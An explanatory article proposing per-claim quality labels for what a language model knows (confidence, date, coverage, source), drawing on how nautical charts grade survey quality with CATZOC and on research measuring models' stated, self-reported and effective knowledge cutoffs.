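# Marking which parts of an AI model's knowledge are out of date or thinly covered

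## What would a quality label on a model's knowledge say?

A large language model, such as Claude, GPT or Gemini, is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Many people now ask these models factual questions, and the answers sound equally confident whether the information in them is solid, out of date or made up. A quality label shows how reliable or how recent the knowledge behind a claim in an answer is. A claim is a single statement that a reader could check on its own, and a long answer contains many. Nautical charts have similar labels that grade each area of the seabed by how well surveyors measured it.

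Readers can't rely on a model's prose in place of a label. *A practical risk framework for large language model use* (Sharpton, Davis and Alexiev, 2026) warns life scientists that models present fabricated citations as fluently and confidently as genuine ones. The information a label could add depends on what a model retains from its training.

### How a model gets its knowledge

Developers build a model in two stages. In pretraining, the model predicts each next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text gathered up to some date. After every batch of predictions, the training software adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the tokens that actually came next slightly more probable. The model learns facts through these adjustments, without anyone entering them by hand. A model that has had to continue "the capital of France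 is" thousands of times ends up with weights that make "Paris" the likely next word. Stored knowledge is whatever the model can state from its weights without looking anything up. In post-training, developers turn this text predictor into an assistant, largely by rewarding the kinds of response that people rate as helpful.

Few developers publish their training data, but the Allen Institute for AI did so for its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then training on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general question answering, and then on long documents. For the larger model, which has 32 billion weights, these three stages took about 47 days and post-training took about nine days.

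A model is much smaller than the text it is trained on. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the smaller Olmo model's pretraining text at 23.7 terabytes and its post-training data at 180 gigabytes. The model's seven billion weights, at the usual two bytes each, take up about 14 gigabytes, or about one part in 1,700 of the pretraining text. The model therefore cannot hold a copy of everything, although it does retain some passages word for word, and outsiders can extract them. Post-training doesn't add much knowledge either. According to *Inherited Weights* (2026), it mostly teaches format, and attempts to add new facts at that stage make the model hallucinate more often, meaning that it confidently states things that are false.

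A model can also forget facts from its training data. *LMEnt* (2025) tracked facts through pretraining and found that the model kept learning and forgetting them throughout, and that it acquired the largest share in the last 20,000 training steps. Even a complete list of a model's training data would therefore not show which facts it can state.

After release, a model's weights stay fixed until the next release. Further training is possible, but Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) say in *LLMLagBench* that it is impractical for large models and can cause "catastrophic forgetting", in which new material damages what the model learned before. The gap between releases can be short: Anthropic published Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and announced its successor ten weeks later in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Even so, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for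 Fable 5.1 gives June 2026 as the end of its knowledge, so the model was at least two months behind on the day it came out and more than four months behind when its replacement arrived. A single date is also a simplification, because the cutoff the developer states, the one the model gives when asked and the one found by testing often differ.

Many assistants avoid the delay by using retrieval, which means fetching documents, for example by web search, and answering from them. Sharpton and colleagues treat this as the normal case by now, but they think it moves the checking problem elsewhere, because a model can still misread the page it has fetched.

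Standard pretraining, as *TiMoE* (2025) describes it, merges text from all periods into one model indiscriminately. Newspapers from 2014 and 2024 adjust the same weights, and their dates aren't stored there as labels. Once training ends, the documents are no longer directly accessible inside the model, which is the main difficulty that *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026) describes.

A label can't be looked up in the weights, so researchers have to get it another way. They can infer it from the model's behaviour or from patterns in its internal activity. They can also build it in during training. *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024) describes giving every pretraining document an identifier and then teaching the model to supply the identifier along with its answer. The TiMoE design trains separate components on separate periods, so that each component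 has a known date. Finally, researchers can use outside records, such as a published training corpus like Olmo's or the dates on web pages the assistant has just fetched.

### One answer, three claims

Suppose that in December 2026 someone asks an assistant, with web search switched off, for a few facts about Lisbon. It replies: "Lisbon is the capital of Portugal. The transport minister is Marta Valadouro. The dock engineer Anselmo Quintão was born on 9 March 1871." Both people are invented for the example. The three sentences have the same form and tone.

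A model's knowledge of a country's capital is reliable, and the capital is unlikely to change. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) notes that language models rarely hallucinate about country capitals because these facts appear repeatedly in training.

The model's answer about the minister can be wrong because she has left office since it was trained. If newspapers named her daily until the training text ended in June 2025, and she resigned that autumn, the model learned the fact correctly and well, but it is now a stale fact, one that was true when the model learned it and has since changed. In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) give a real example. They asked a Llama 2 model, with training data ending in September 2022, who governed Pennsylvania in 2024.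 It named Tom Wolf, who was governor at the cutoff, instead of Josh Shapiro.

Outdated facts do more damage when a model relies on them to answer a question that doesn't ask for them directly. Pęzik and colleagues asked a Llama 3.1 model whether a certain level of lead in factory workers' blood called for action. That level had become the European Union's limit in February 2024, but the model relied on older, laxer American thresholds and didn't indicate that its information might be out of date.

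The engineer's birthday will never change, but a model can still get it wrong if it saw the date only once in training, or never. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. A model can't work out a birthday from a pattern, and the 364 wrong dates look as plausible as the right one. The paper also derives a lower bound on errors in a simplified setting. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a freshly pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays. Post-training can then reduce errors, for instance by teaching the model to decline to answer.

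These two failures are harder to tell apart than the example suggests. In *In-Cell Learning* (2026), a small model answered none of 324 questions about drugs that the American regulator approved between 2024 and 2026, but 53% of those about household drugs such as Tylenol and Ozempic. Further controls showed that the gap came from how well known the drugs were, and that the model had very little information about obscure drugs of any date. An earlier version of the paper had attributed the gap to a cutoff date, which would produce a similar pattern.

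### Why one number is not enough

The obvious label is a confidence figure, the probability that a claim is correct. The model may generate this figure, or software may compute it from the model's output. A good figure is calibrated, which means that, for example, about 80% of the claims marked 80% are correct.

Suppose the Lisbon answer has a 99% chance of being right about the capital, and a 49% chance each for the minister and the birthday. If the assistant gives one figure for the whole answer, it might be the average, 66%, or the chance that all three claims are right, 24%. Both figures are too low for the capital, and the average is also too high for the other two claims.

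Separate figures are better, but the minister and the birthday both get 49% for different reasons. A claim is right today if it was right at the date of the knowledge and has not changed since. For the minister, there might be a 98% chance that the model had the right name in June 2025 and a 50% chance that she has kept the job for the eighteen months since then, which gives 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.49. A birthday cannot change, so its 49% is the chance that the model has the right date.

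The number is enough for someone placing a bet, but someone who wants the right answer also needs to know how to find it, and that differs between the two cases. Checking this week's news takes a minute and shows who the minister is. Finding the birthday may require an archive, because a web search may only turn up the one page that the model learned from. If somebody saves the answers and rereads them a year later, the 49% for the minister will be too high, while the figure for the birthday will still be as accurate as it was.

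This assumes that someone can supply the 50% chance of change, which the usual confidence measures do not seem to include. Elbadry and colleagues tested whether existing measures of uncertainty, consistency and correctness could detect facts that had changed since training, and scored them by AUROC. AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen positive case (here, a changed fact) a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Across six models, the measures scored between 0.49 and 0.56.

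The models in that test are small and old, with training data ending in June 2024 at the latest, and the main questions covered only heads of government, coaches, chairs and owners. Still, there is reason to expect similar results elsewhere, because a model's confidence largely reflects how strongly its training text supports an answer. The text strongly supported Valadouro and did not include her resignation. A model could in principle lower its confidence in all answers about ministers because ministers are replaced. The models do seem to contain some information of that sort, since a detector that Elbadry and colleagues trained on their internal activity reached 0.80 to 0.93.

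### The four parts of a label

A full label would give the probability that the claim is correct, the date of the knowledge behind it, the depth of coverage and the source. For the Lisbon answer, with invented entries, it might look like this:

| Claim | Probability correct today | Date of knowledge | Coverage | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lisbon is the capital | 99% | June 2025, hardly matters | Very deep | Countless documents, no single one |
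| Valadouro is transport minister | 49% | June 2025, matters a great deal | Deep | News reports up to June 2025 |
| Quintão was born on 9 March 1871 | 49% | Does not matter | One page | A local history website |

The date is the last point at which the model's material supported the claim. It is of little use to a reader without some idea of volatility, meaning how quickly facts of that kind tend to change.

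Coverage is how much the training data contained about the subject. It affects the probability but doesn't determine it. Sharpton and colleagues point out that training text contains errors and outdated statements. A popular mistake can have very deep coverage.

The source entry records a claim's provenance, meaning the document it came from and that document's date. This entry is the one that lets a reader check the claim without trusting the model at all. But it fits stored knowledge poorly, because the best-supported claims have no particular source. For the capital, naming one document out of thousands would be close to arbitrary.

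Assistants already have a cruder way of marking weak knowledge, which is to abstain by declining to answer or saying that they do not know. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1, which shares its weights with Fable 5.1, on questions from 41 topics without web access, and graded each answer as correct, incorrect or an abstention. The model abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, but gave more incorrect answers as well as more correct ones, and its net score hardly changed.

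Abstention is a label with only two values, answer or decline, so it loses information. An assistant that declines to name the minister withholds a name that was right in June 2025 and that a reader could have checked. Most popular benchmarks discourage even abstention, because they mark it as a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues show that a model scores best under such marking by guessing every time.

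### What a label has to achieve

A label must be accurate, and calibration alone does not ensure that. If 70% of a model's claims are right, software that labels every claim "70%" is perfectly calibrated but no better than chance at telling right claims from wrong ones (an AUROC of 0.5). The part of the label about dates is also hard to check, because the grader's knowledge can be out of date too. Pęzik and colleagues used a second model to grade answers, and they warn that it may give high marks to an answer saying George Foreman is still alive, although he died in March 2025.

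The label must also be specific to the claim. A general notice that an assistant can make mistakes is accurate, as is a single cutoff date for the whole model, but neither shows that the name of a country's minister is more likely to be out of date than the name of its capital.

Readers must also act on the label. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people hard medical questions along with an AI's answers, half of them wrong. Some participants saw no uncertainty marks; others saw them on the whole answer, on each step of the reasoning or on each word. Marks on single words, the most specific kind, made people agree with the AI more. Marks on reasoning steps made them check less through web searches or the links provided. None of the marks reliably improved the participants' answers, though the difficulty of the questions may be part of the reason.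 All the marks showed only confidence, with no date or measure of coverage.

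## How do nautical charts mark survey quality, and do mariners use the marks?

Most nautical charts combine surveys from very different periods. Measuring the seabed is slow, so the national hydrographic offices that publish charts use old measurements wherever they have no new ones. Hydro International's *Safe Navigation with Uncertain Hydrographic Data* describes some of the sources as modern and comprehensive and others as ancient. On a chart, depths from a survey ship that scanned the whole seabed with sonar last year can look much the same as neighbouring depths from the 1880s, when a crew lowered a weighted line every few hundred metres.

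Many paper charts have a source diagram, a small map that outlines the area of each survey and gives its year, the authority responsible, its scale and sometimes its method. The International Hydrographic Organization (IHO), through which national offices agree on chart standards, said in its *Summary Report on a Survey by the Data Quality Working Group* (2012) that the diagram only helps mariners who can work out how a survey's date and method affect its quality. Electronic charts don't have the diagram, although they contain the same mixture of surveys, as a Dutch proposal to the IHO (2016) pointed out.

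Electronic charts instead use a grade called the "category of zone of confidence", or CATZOC. Under S-57, the data standard for these charts, every area that shows depths must have one, with no gaps or overlaps between zones. Some paper charts now include a diagram of the same zones.

### The six categories

The IHO explains the categories in its guide S-67. They depend on how far a charted depth may be from its true position, how wrong the depth itself may be, and how thoroughly the surveyors searched the seabed.

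| Category | Position error | Depth error | Seabed coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 5 m + 5% of depth | 0.5 m + 1% of depth | Full search; significant features found and measured |
| A2 | 20 m | 1 m + 2% of depth | Full search; significant features found and measured |
| B | 50 m | 1 m + 2% of depth | No full search; uncharted hazards not expected but may exist |
| C | 500 m | 2 m + 5% of depth | No full search; depth anomalies may be expected |
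| D | Worse than C | Worse than C | No full search; large depth anomalies may be expected |
| U | Unassessed | Unassessed | Unassessed |

An area must meet all three criteria for a category, so its weakest result determines its rating. A survey that left gaps between its tracks can get no higher than a B, however good its instruments were.

The IHO's *Guidelines and Recommendations for Hydrographic Offices for the Allocation of CATZOC/QOBD Values* (2025) describe how twelve national offices choose the category. The offices use recorded accuracy and coverage for recent surveys, and rules about age and method for older surveys, which often lack those records. Some offices later lower a category because time has passed, a natural disaster has struck or the seabed is unstable. Grading older surveys requires judgement, and a 2010 study cited in the IHO's summary report found that offices graded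 them quite differently. A ship crossing an ocean may stay in the same category while the real quality of the data changes.

### What the categories mean for 10 metres of water

A ship with a draught of 8 metres extends 8 metres below the surface. Where the chart shows a depth of 10 metres, the captain expects 2 metres of water under the keel. In an A1 zone the depth error is 0.5 m plus 1% of 10 m, or 0.6 m, so the real depth could be as little as 9.4 m. The table gives the same calculation for each category, leaving out tides, waves and how much lower a ship sits in the water when moving.

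| Category | Depth error at 10 m | Shallowest depth within that error | Water under the keel |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.6 m | 9.4 m | 1.4 m |
| A2 | 1.2 m | 8.8 m | 0.8 m |
| B | 1.2 m | 8.8 m | 0.8 m, barring an undetected hazard |
| C | 2.5 m | 7.5 m | None; the ship is 0.5 m too deep |
| D | More than 2.5 m | Less than 7.5 m | None |
| U | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

A ship may therefore have ample water at a charted depth in one zone but run aground at the same charted depth in another. A captain who wants at least a metre under the keel needs a charted depth of about 9.6 metres in A1, 10.2 in A2 and 11.6 in C. The limits apply at 95% confidence, so some risk remains that the depth is off by more, as roughly one measured depth in twenty may be.

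A2 and B zones have the same depth error here, but B is less safe. The depth error applies only to places that surveyors measured. In a B zone, an unmeasured rock may lie between two survey tracks, and no allowance on the charted depths covers that. A shoal in a C zone may also lie 500 metres from its charted position.

### Do mariners use them?

In 2011 the IHO's data quality working group sent mariners a questionnaire about how charts mark survey quality. More than 600 replied, and the group analysed 574 of the replies. Most came from people with over ten years' experience at sea.

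Of the 193 who answered the question about electronic charts, 149 (77%) said they did not use the CATZOC display. Use was much higher on paper charts. Among people whose paper charts had a zone diagram, 82 of 109 (75%) used it, and 73% used the older source diagrams. The IHO concluded that mariners disliked the electronic presentation rather than the grades.

That is plausible, but some of the gap between 75% and 23% probably comes from a difference in who was asked. The group put the question about using a paper diagram only to respondents who had already said that their charts had one, which left out people who had never noticed it. The question about electronic charts had no such filter.

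The electronic display marks each zone with a pattern of stars, with more stars for better data, and the mariner can switch the pattern on or off. Kastrisios and Ware (2021), in *S-57 CATZOC to S-101 QoBD*, list the criticisms of this display: the stars clutter the screen, dominate it at night, may not be visible in small areas, and hide good data more than bad. A navigator who wants to see where the dangers are has good reason to switch the stars off.

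Design can't be the whole explanation, though, because about a quarter of the people with diagrams on paper didn't use those either. When picking a reason from a list, they most often chose having travelled the same route many times before. Those who wrote in their own reason most often said they trusted the charts to be correct, which gave them no reason to look at a quality label.

Many respondents also misread the marks. Charts print some depths in upright digits to show that they come from older or less detailed sources. Only 44% said they knew what the upright digits meant, and only 36% of those could explain them; a common guess was that the number was in different units. Respondents did no better with the abbreviation "Rep'd (1999)", which marks a danger that someone reported in 1999 and nobody has confirmed. Most explanations left out the lack of confirmation. The grading was strict,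 and a mariner who steers around the danger is safe either way, but those explanations missed the information about quality. Two thirds of those who answered a question on training said they had not had enough.

Hydro International goes further than these figures, reporting that mariners did not understand CATZOC well, did not like it and could not make adequate decisions with it. The IHO's summary shows clearly that mariners didn't use CATZOC, but it includes no test of whether they understood the six categories. Poor understanding may well have persisted. *ECDIS knowledge gaps exposed*, an article on the trade site Infomarine, summarises 5,000 later assessments of ships' bridge teams and lists CATZOC among the things that many respondents misunderstood, but it doesn't say how many.

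The British report *Grounding of bulk carrier Indian Partnership* describes a ship that ran aground in Indonesian waters, in an area that the electronic chart marked as category C. The company's safety manual advised caution in C zones, but the voyage plan took the ship close between two charted shoals because nobody had reviewed all the information on the chart when planning the route. Marine Link reports that the crew had reversed the track of their previous voyage, which they had completed without incident. On that voyage the ship carried no cargo and had a draught of at most 8.9 metres. Relying on a familiar route resembles the most common excuse in the questionnaire. It is a weak excuse, because a safe passage shows only that there was enough water for that draught on that exact track.

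In April 2016, the Dutch freighter Nova Cura struck bottom at full operating speed near the Greek island of Lesbos and was a total loss, according to the Dutch Safety Board's *Digital navigation*. Its chart display had indicated a depth of 112 metres there, TradeWinds reported. The crew had prepared for a route west of the island. When their destination changed, they entered new waypoints to the north of it without consulting any other information. The Nautical Institute's *Nova Cura* (2017) summarises the Board's view that the display's modern look obscures how unreliable the underlying chart data may be, so checking the CATZOC is essential.

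### What the reform changed

An area can also keep a high CATZOC grade after its seabed has moved, a fault that training would not fix. The Goodwin Sands, a sandbank off the south-east coast of England, moved 1,500 metres between two surveys twelve years apart, leaving sand that dries out at low tide where there had been 20 metres of water. The chart graded the area A1 because the latest survey, in September 2009, was excellent. A few years later, according to Hydro International, the banks were probably several hundred metres from their charted positions, while A1 implied an error of about five metres.

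S-57 has not changed since November 2000, according to the Instituto Hidrográfico's *Standard S-100*, so substantial reform had to wait for its successor, S-101. After the questionnaire, the working group decided to leave CATZOC out of the new standard. Charts would store position error, depth error and coverage separately, and the ship's display would combine them into a single indicator, which might also account for the tide and the ship's draught. The indicator would then show mariners approximately whether their ship could safely enter an area at that time.

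By 2021 the group had partly changed its position. The IHO's *Alternatives for Modelling of Quality of Bathymetric Data* (2021) recommended restoring CATZOC alongside the separate measures, at least while ships use both old and new charts. The group doubted that software could convert old charts to the new scheme consistently. Mariners were also more familiar with the term "zone of confidence" than with its intended replacement, "quality of bathymetric data".

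The version the IHO finally adopted, S-101 Edition 2.0.0, came into force on 1 January 2026, according to the IHO's *ENC & ECDIS*, and S-57 charts remain in use during the transition. According to the 2025 guidelines, the new version keeps the six letters and adds numbers, from 1 for the best data to 5 for the worst, with 6 for unassessed. It also grades position, depth and coverage separately, with a special value for ocean deeper than 200 metres, where the seabed poses no threat to ships on the surface.

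The new standard also records how likely the seabed is to change, which in principle solves the Goodwin Sands problem. The IHO's *Options for Modelling of Quality of Bathymetric Data and Spatial Quality* (2023) includes a draft of how this could work. Under the draft, a hydrographic office classes an area as unlikely to change, or as likely to change with or without becoming much shallower. For a changeable area, it can enter several grades in advance, each with its own dates, so that a new survey might count as A1 for two years, then B, then C. After an earthquake or hurricane, the office lowers the affected area to D until someone surveys it again. The working group had wanted to remove the category for change, partly because offices would struggle to assess it in remote areas, but the standard kept it.

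Progress on the display has been slower. The working group once favoured a wash of red, amber and green, which mariners had also liked, but the IHO's *Conditional visualization methodology of Quality of Bathymetric Data* (2019) records that the group later abandoned it. The group also rejected the stars. Kastrisios and Ware (2022), in *Data Quality Indicators for Bathymetric Data on ECDIS Display*, tested five replacements, including see-through textures of lines or dots that a navigator can count to read the grade. The IHO has since included the line and dot textures in an alternate catalogue of chart symbols, according to the Center for Coastal and Ocean Mapping's *Innovative Approaches to Support Precision Navigation*. The IHO (2025) reported that its chart working group had agreed only to consider further development of displays that automatically allow for depth and position errors.

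### What a language model lacks

The comparison with language models holds up well in one respect. Hydrographers learned to separate the accuracy of a measurement, the thoroughness of the search and the time since the survey, and a label for a model's claims has to separate much the same things. The survey data for the Goodwin Sands, like the information about the minister in the Lisbon example, was good when somebody collected it and is wrong now.

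Charts have these labels because surveyors logged when and how they measured each area. Where the log is missing, hydrographic offices use rules based on the survey's age, and they disagree with one another. At best, a model's stored knowledge is like these old surveys with missing logs. The weights contain no log, and the developer's list of training documents can't replace one because the model doesn't retain everything in those documents.

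Hydrographic offices also grade surveys on a shared scale. Brazil and Norway can use the same table because both measure in metres, and a later survey can show that a grade was wrong. For models, a calibrated probability could provide part of a shared, testable scale, but there is no agreed table for the rest of the label, such as one for how many documents about a subject are needed for a B.

Even with such a table, a reader could do less with the grade than a mariner can. If a depth may be wrong by 2.5 metres, the mariner can stay safe by assuming the water is 2.5 metres shallower. A reader who is unsure of a minister's name can't adjust it in this way, and can only look it up or do without it. The seabed also has coordinates, so every point falls into exactly one zone, but nobody can draw a complete map of the claims a model might make.

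The grade on a chart comes from people who examine the survey records. When a model states its own confidence, the same weights produce both the claim and the grade, so a gap in the training text can cause errors in both. A separate program or a second model can do the grading, though it may have the same gaps. Hydrographic offices are not fully independent either, since they grade their own charts, but they have evidence from outside the chart.

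Finally, charts have a category U, for "unassessed". A D means that somebody examined the data and found it poor, while a U means that nobody has examined it yet. Models don't make this distinction by default, and they answer questions on subjects that no one has tested in the same tone as any other. Declining to answer doesn't make the distinction either, because the reader can't tell whether the model's knowledge is known to be poor or has never been checked. This category would be the easiest part of the chart to copy, since it requires only a list of what the developer has tested, but an honest developer would have to put a U on most of what its model can say. Hydrographers faced the same embarrassment, and the IHO's *New ways of representing quality of bathymetric data for surface navigation* responds by calling for a "significant cultural shift", so that a high-quality chart means one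 that represents the quality of its data accurately, even if much of that data is old.

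## When does a model's knowledge end?

A chart's source diagram gives the year of each survey. The nearest equivalent for a language model is its cutoff date, but one model can have three different cutoffs. OpenAI released GPT-OSS-120B in August 2025. According to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, the company gave June 2024 as the end of the model's training data, which is the stated cutoff. When Pęzik and colleagues asked the model for the date, it gave September 2021, its self-reported cutoff. They then tested it on the news, and its scores dropped at September 2023. That date is an effective cutoff, the point up to which tests show that a model knows a given subject. A model can have a different effective cutoff for each subject tested.

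### What developers publish

Anthropic publishes two dates for each model. The "training data cutoff" is the end of the data used in training. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* defines the "reliable knowledge cutoff" as the date through which the model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". Both dates are June 2026 for Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* gives January 2026 as both dates for the previous model. Anthropic's *Models overview* gives June 2026 for all four models in the current range.

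The two dates differ for some older models that are still on sale. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.6* gives August 2025 as the reliable date and January 2026 as the training date. The model's training data may therefore include something about an event in November 2025, but Anthropic doesn't vouch for what the model knows about it. For Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic gives February and July 2025. The public web text in Haiku's training data stops in February, according to Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card*, so the later material probably came from other sources, such as data Anthropic bought or commissioned.

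Readers learn more from two dates than from one, but the two are easy to mix up. Anthropic's help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives one date per model and always describes it as the end of the training data. The date for Haiku 4.5 is the training date, July 2025, but the date for Sonnet 4.6 is the reliable date, August 2025, five months before its training data ends.

OpenAI gives the exact day of a model's knowledge cutoff. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) lists 16 February 2026 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30 April 2026 for GPT-6 Astra. Google gives March 2026 for Gemini 3.8 Flash but adds that the model's knowledge of some domains stops in January 2025. Nvidia dates the stages of training separately. The pretraining data for Nemotron 3 Ultra runs to September 2025 and the post-training data to May 2026, according to *Beyond Passing Tests*. The same review found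 no stated cutoff for models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot.

California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish the period over which they collected their training data, and developers report the latest date of collection in the European Commission's template for training-data summaries. But text can be years older than its collection date, since a developer can collect a page in 2023 that somebody wrote in 2016.

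### Old text in new data

Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, introduced the effective cutoff to measure the consequences of this. They wanted to know which version of a changing document a model's knowledge most resembles, and they measured the resemblance by perplexity. To compute it, software feeds a text to the model and records the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. For a text of N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N:

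perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + … + log p_N) / N)

If the model gives every token a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10; at one in five, it is 5. A lower perplexity means the model predicts the text better, usually because it has trained on something similar.

The researchers took about 5,000 of Wikipedia's most edited articles and downloaded a monthly version of each from April 2016 to April 2023. They computed a model's perplexity on the opening of each version, discarded the most extreme values and averaged the rest by month. The month with the lowest average was the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

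For three models trained on a public collection called the Pile, the lowest point was March 2020, the date of the Pile's copy of Wikipedia. The Pile's makers had included that copy three times. The training data for RedPajama, a newer model, included a complete copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but the model's lowest point was in mid-2019.

Cheng and colleagues found two reasons for this in the training data. The first is that each new edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that most developers rely on, contains a good deal of old text. This includes Wikipedia articles that other websites copied years ago and never updated. More than 80% of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama's data were versions from before 2023. The second is that software for removing duplicates misses copies that differ slightly, such as in spacing or citation numbers, so the data may contain many copies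 of an old version of an article and only one of the current version.

Two further results support this explanation. FalconRW's developers excluded Wikipedia's own site from its training data, but the model still had an effective cutoff for Wikipedia of around January 2020, because other sites had copied the articles. When researchers trained a model on a version of the Pile without duplicates, including the extra copies of the March 2020 Wikipedia, the model's effective cutoff moved earlier.

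A fact can therefore be out of date in a model even if it changed well before the stated cutoff. If the Lisbon minister had taken office only a month before the training text ended, most pages about her ministry would still have named her predecessor.

The method shows which period's text dominates, not the last event a model knows about. RedPajama, for example, did train on the 2023 Wikipedia and may be able to state facts from it. The method also needs the model's token probabilities, so the main results cover only open models, all now old. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) has since applied it to five more models.

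### Testing models on the news

LLMLagBench, the test by Pęzik and colleagues, needs only a model's answers, so it also works on closed models. The researchers gathered about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 and grouped them by story. A language model drafted about 8,400 questions from this news, and the researchers checked them by hand and kept 1,713, or about seven for each week. They kept a question only if nobody could have reliably answered it before the event. For example, they could keep a question about the victim of a shooting at a New York hotel in December 2024, but not one about the date of Cinco de Mayo, which is always 5 May.

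Each model had to answer briefly, without speculating, or write "I don't know". A second model compared the answer with the correct one and gave 0 for no overlap, 1 for a partial match and 2 for a full match. On a sample of 500 questions, its marks agreed well with those of two human markers (0.81 and 0.83 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

The last step is to sort the scores by date and find where they drop. A changepoint detection algorithm does this by dividing the scores into periods so that each score is close to its period's average. It adds a penalty for each division, because otherwise it would put every score in its own period. Suppose eight consecutive scores are 2, 2, 1, 2, 0, 0, 1, 0. Their average is 1, and the squared distances from it add up to 6. If the algorithm divides them in the middle, the averages are 1.75 and 0.25, and the squared distances add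 up to 1.5. The division reduces the total by 4.5, so the algorithm makes it if the penalty is smaller than that.

For Claude Sonnet 4, with a stated cutoff of January 2025, the algorithm found two drops, in February 2023 and December 2024. The average score was 1.25 before the first, 0.93 between them and 0.05 after the second. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the main pretraining data may have ended in early 2023, and that Anthropic then added a limited amount of newer text.

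The second drop is clearly the edge of the model's knowledge, but there are two reasons to doubt their reading of the first. One is that Sonnet 4 abstained on 28.7% of questions in the first period and 46.8% in the second, and an abstention presumably scores 0, like a wrong answer. If so, the answers it did give averaged about 1.75 in both periods (1.25 ÷ 0.713 and 0.93 ÷ 0.532), which means it answered less often after February 2023 but no less accurately. It may have known less about later events, or its post-training may have taught it to decline questions about recent ones.

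The other reason is that more than a dozen of the 35 models in the paper, from nine different developers, have a drop in February 2023. It's unlikely that all nine developers ended a stage of training in the same month. They may have shared a source of web text that became thinner then, or the questions may cover more obscure stories from that point on.

GPT-OSS-120B averaged 0.72 before September 2023 and 0.19 after. Abstentions rose only from 5.9% to 32.2%, which doesn't explain the drop, and the answers the model attempted became much worse. The exact month of the drop is less certain. On the benchmark's public leaderboard, where Pęzik and colleagues publish scores by date, the model averages 0.79 for 2022, 0.46 for 2023, 0.24 for 2024 and 0.11 for 2025. This looks more like a gradual decline than a sudden drop, but the algorithm can only fit sudden changes. If OpenAI's date is right,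 the 2025 score must come from lucky guesses and marking errors. The 2024 score is twice as high, so the model may well have seen some text from that year, as OpenAI says.

### Why knowledge thins out before the cutoff

The leaderboard also covers some newer models, and shows how their scores change as the stated cutoff approaches.

| Model | Stated cutoff | Average for 2023 | Six months before cutoff | Three months before | Month of cutoff |
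|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | September 2024 | 1.76 | 1.64 | 1.46 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | January 2025 | 1.80 | 1.69 | 1.71 | 0.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | August 2025 | 1.38 | 0.62 | 0.14 | 0.00 |

Each monthly figure is based on only about 30 questions, and the cutoff date used for Opus 4.5 may be the later of Anthropic's two. Still, all three models had little knowledge of their official cutoff month, and Opus 4.5 also had little knowledge of the months before it.

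One cause is that people keep writing about an event for years. The first reports appear within hours, and follow-up articles, court judgments, encyclopedia entries and passing mentions in other stories come later. Suppose an event produces 100 pages in its first month and 10 in each month after that. If the training text ends in June 2025, it contains 340 pages about an event from June 2023, 110 about one from May 2025, and perhaps 25 about one from the last week of June. The model has far fewer chances to learn about the latest event, even though its training data includes every page about it that existed at the time.

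Training in stages can also make a stated cutoff misleading. Nemotron 3 Ultra's post-training data runs eight months past its pretraining data, but post-training adds few facts. A developer who states the later date describes the data accurately, but the model may have learned very little about those eight months.

How much a model's knowledge thins out varies a good deal. Gemini 3 Pro still scored 1.57 on events from November 2024, two months before its stated cutoff, and then fell to 0.63 and 0.14. LLMLagBench is weighted towards prominent news. On average, ten outlets had reported each story, so models had several articles to learn from even for the latest events. All the questions come from eleven British and American news sites, and about a third of the questions come from the *Independent*. A model's knowledge of less widely reported events probably thins out sooner.

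### Measurements on models from 2026

The most recent measurements come from FinCutBench, which tests financial knowledge. Li and colleagues wrote 200 questions for each month from January 2023 to September 2026, half in Chinese about China and half in English about the United States. Each question concerns a fact that became public that month, such as an interest rate decision. The model has to pick one of four answers, so abstentions can't mask its knowledge, but guessing alone can score 25%.

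The researchers then fitted a three-part line to the monthly accuracy, with a high level, a straight decline and a low level. The table shows the month when each model reached the low level. To see how much this date depended on the choice of questions, they repeated the analysis on 1,000 random resamples. The last column shows the range of the middle 90% of the resulting dates.

| Model | Stated cutoff | Accuracy reaches low level | Range in resamples |
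|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | June 2026 | June 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 February 2026 | June 2026 | March to June 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | March 2026 | March to June 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | June 2026 | March to July 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | February 2025 | July 2024 to April 2025 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | None | June 2026 | June to July 2026 |

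To check whether questions from later months were simply harder to guess, Li and colleagues gave the same questions to four older models, whose accuracy stayed close to 25% on average.

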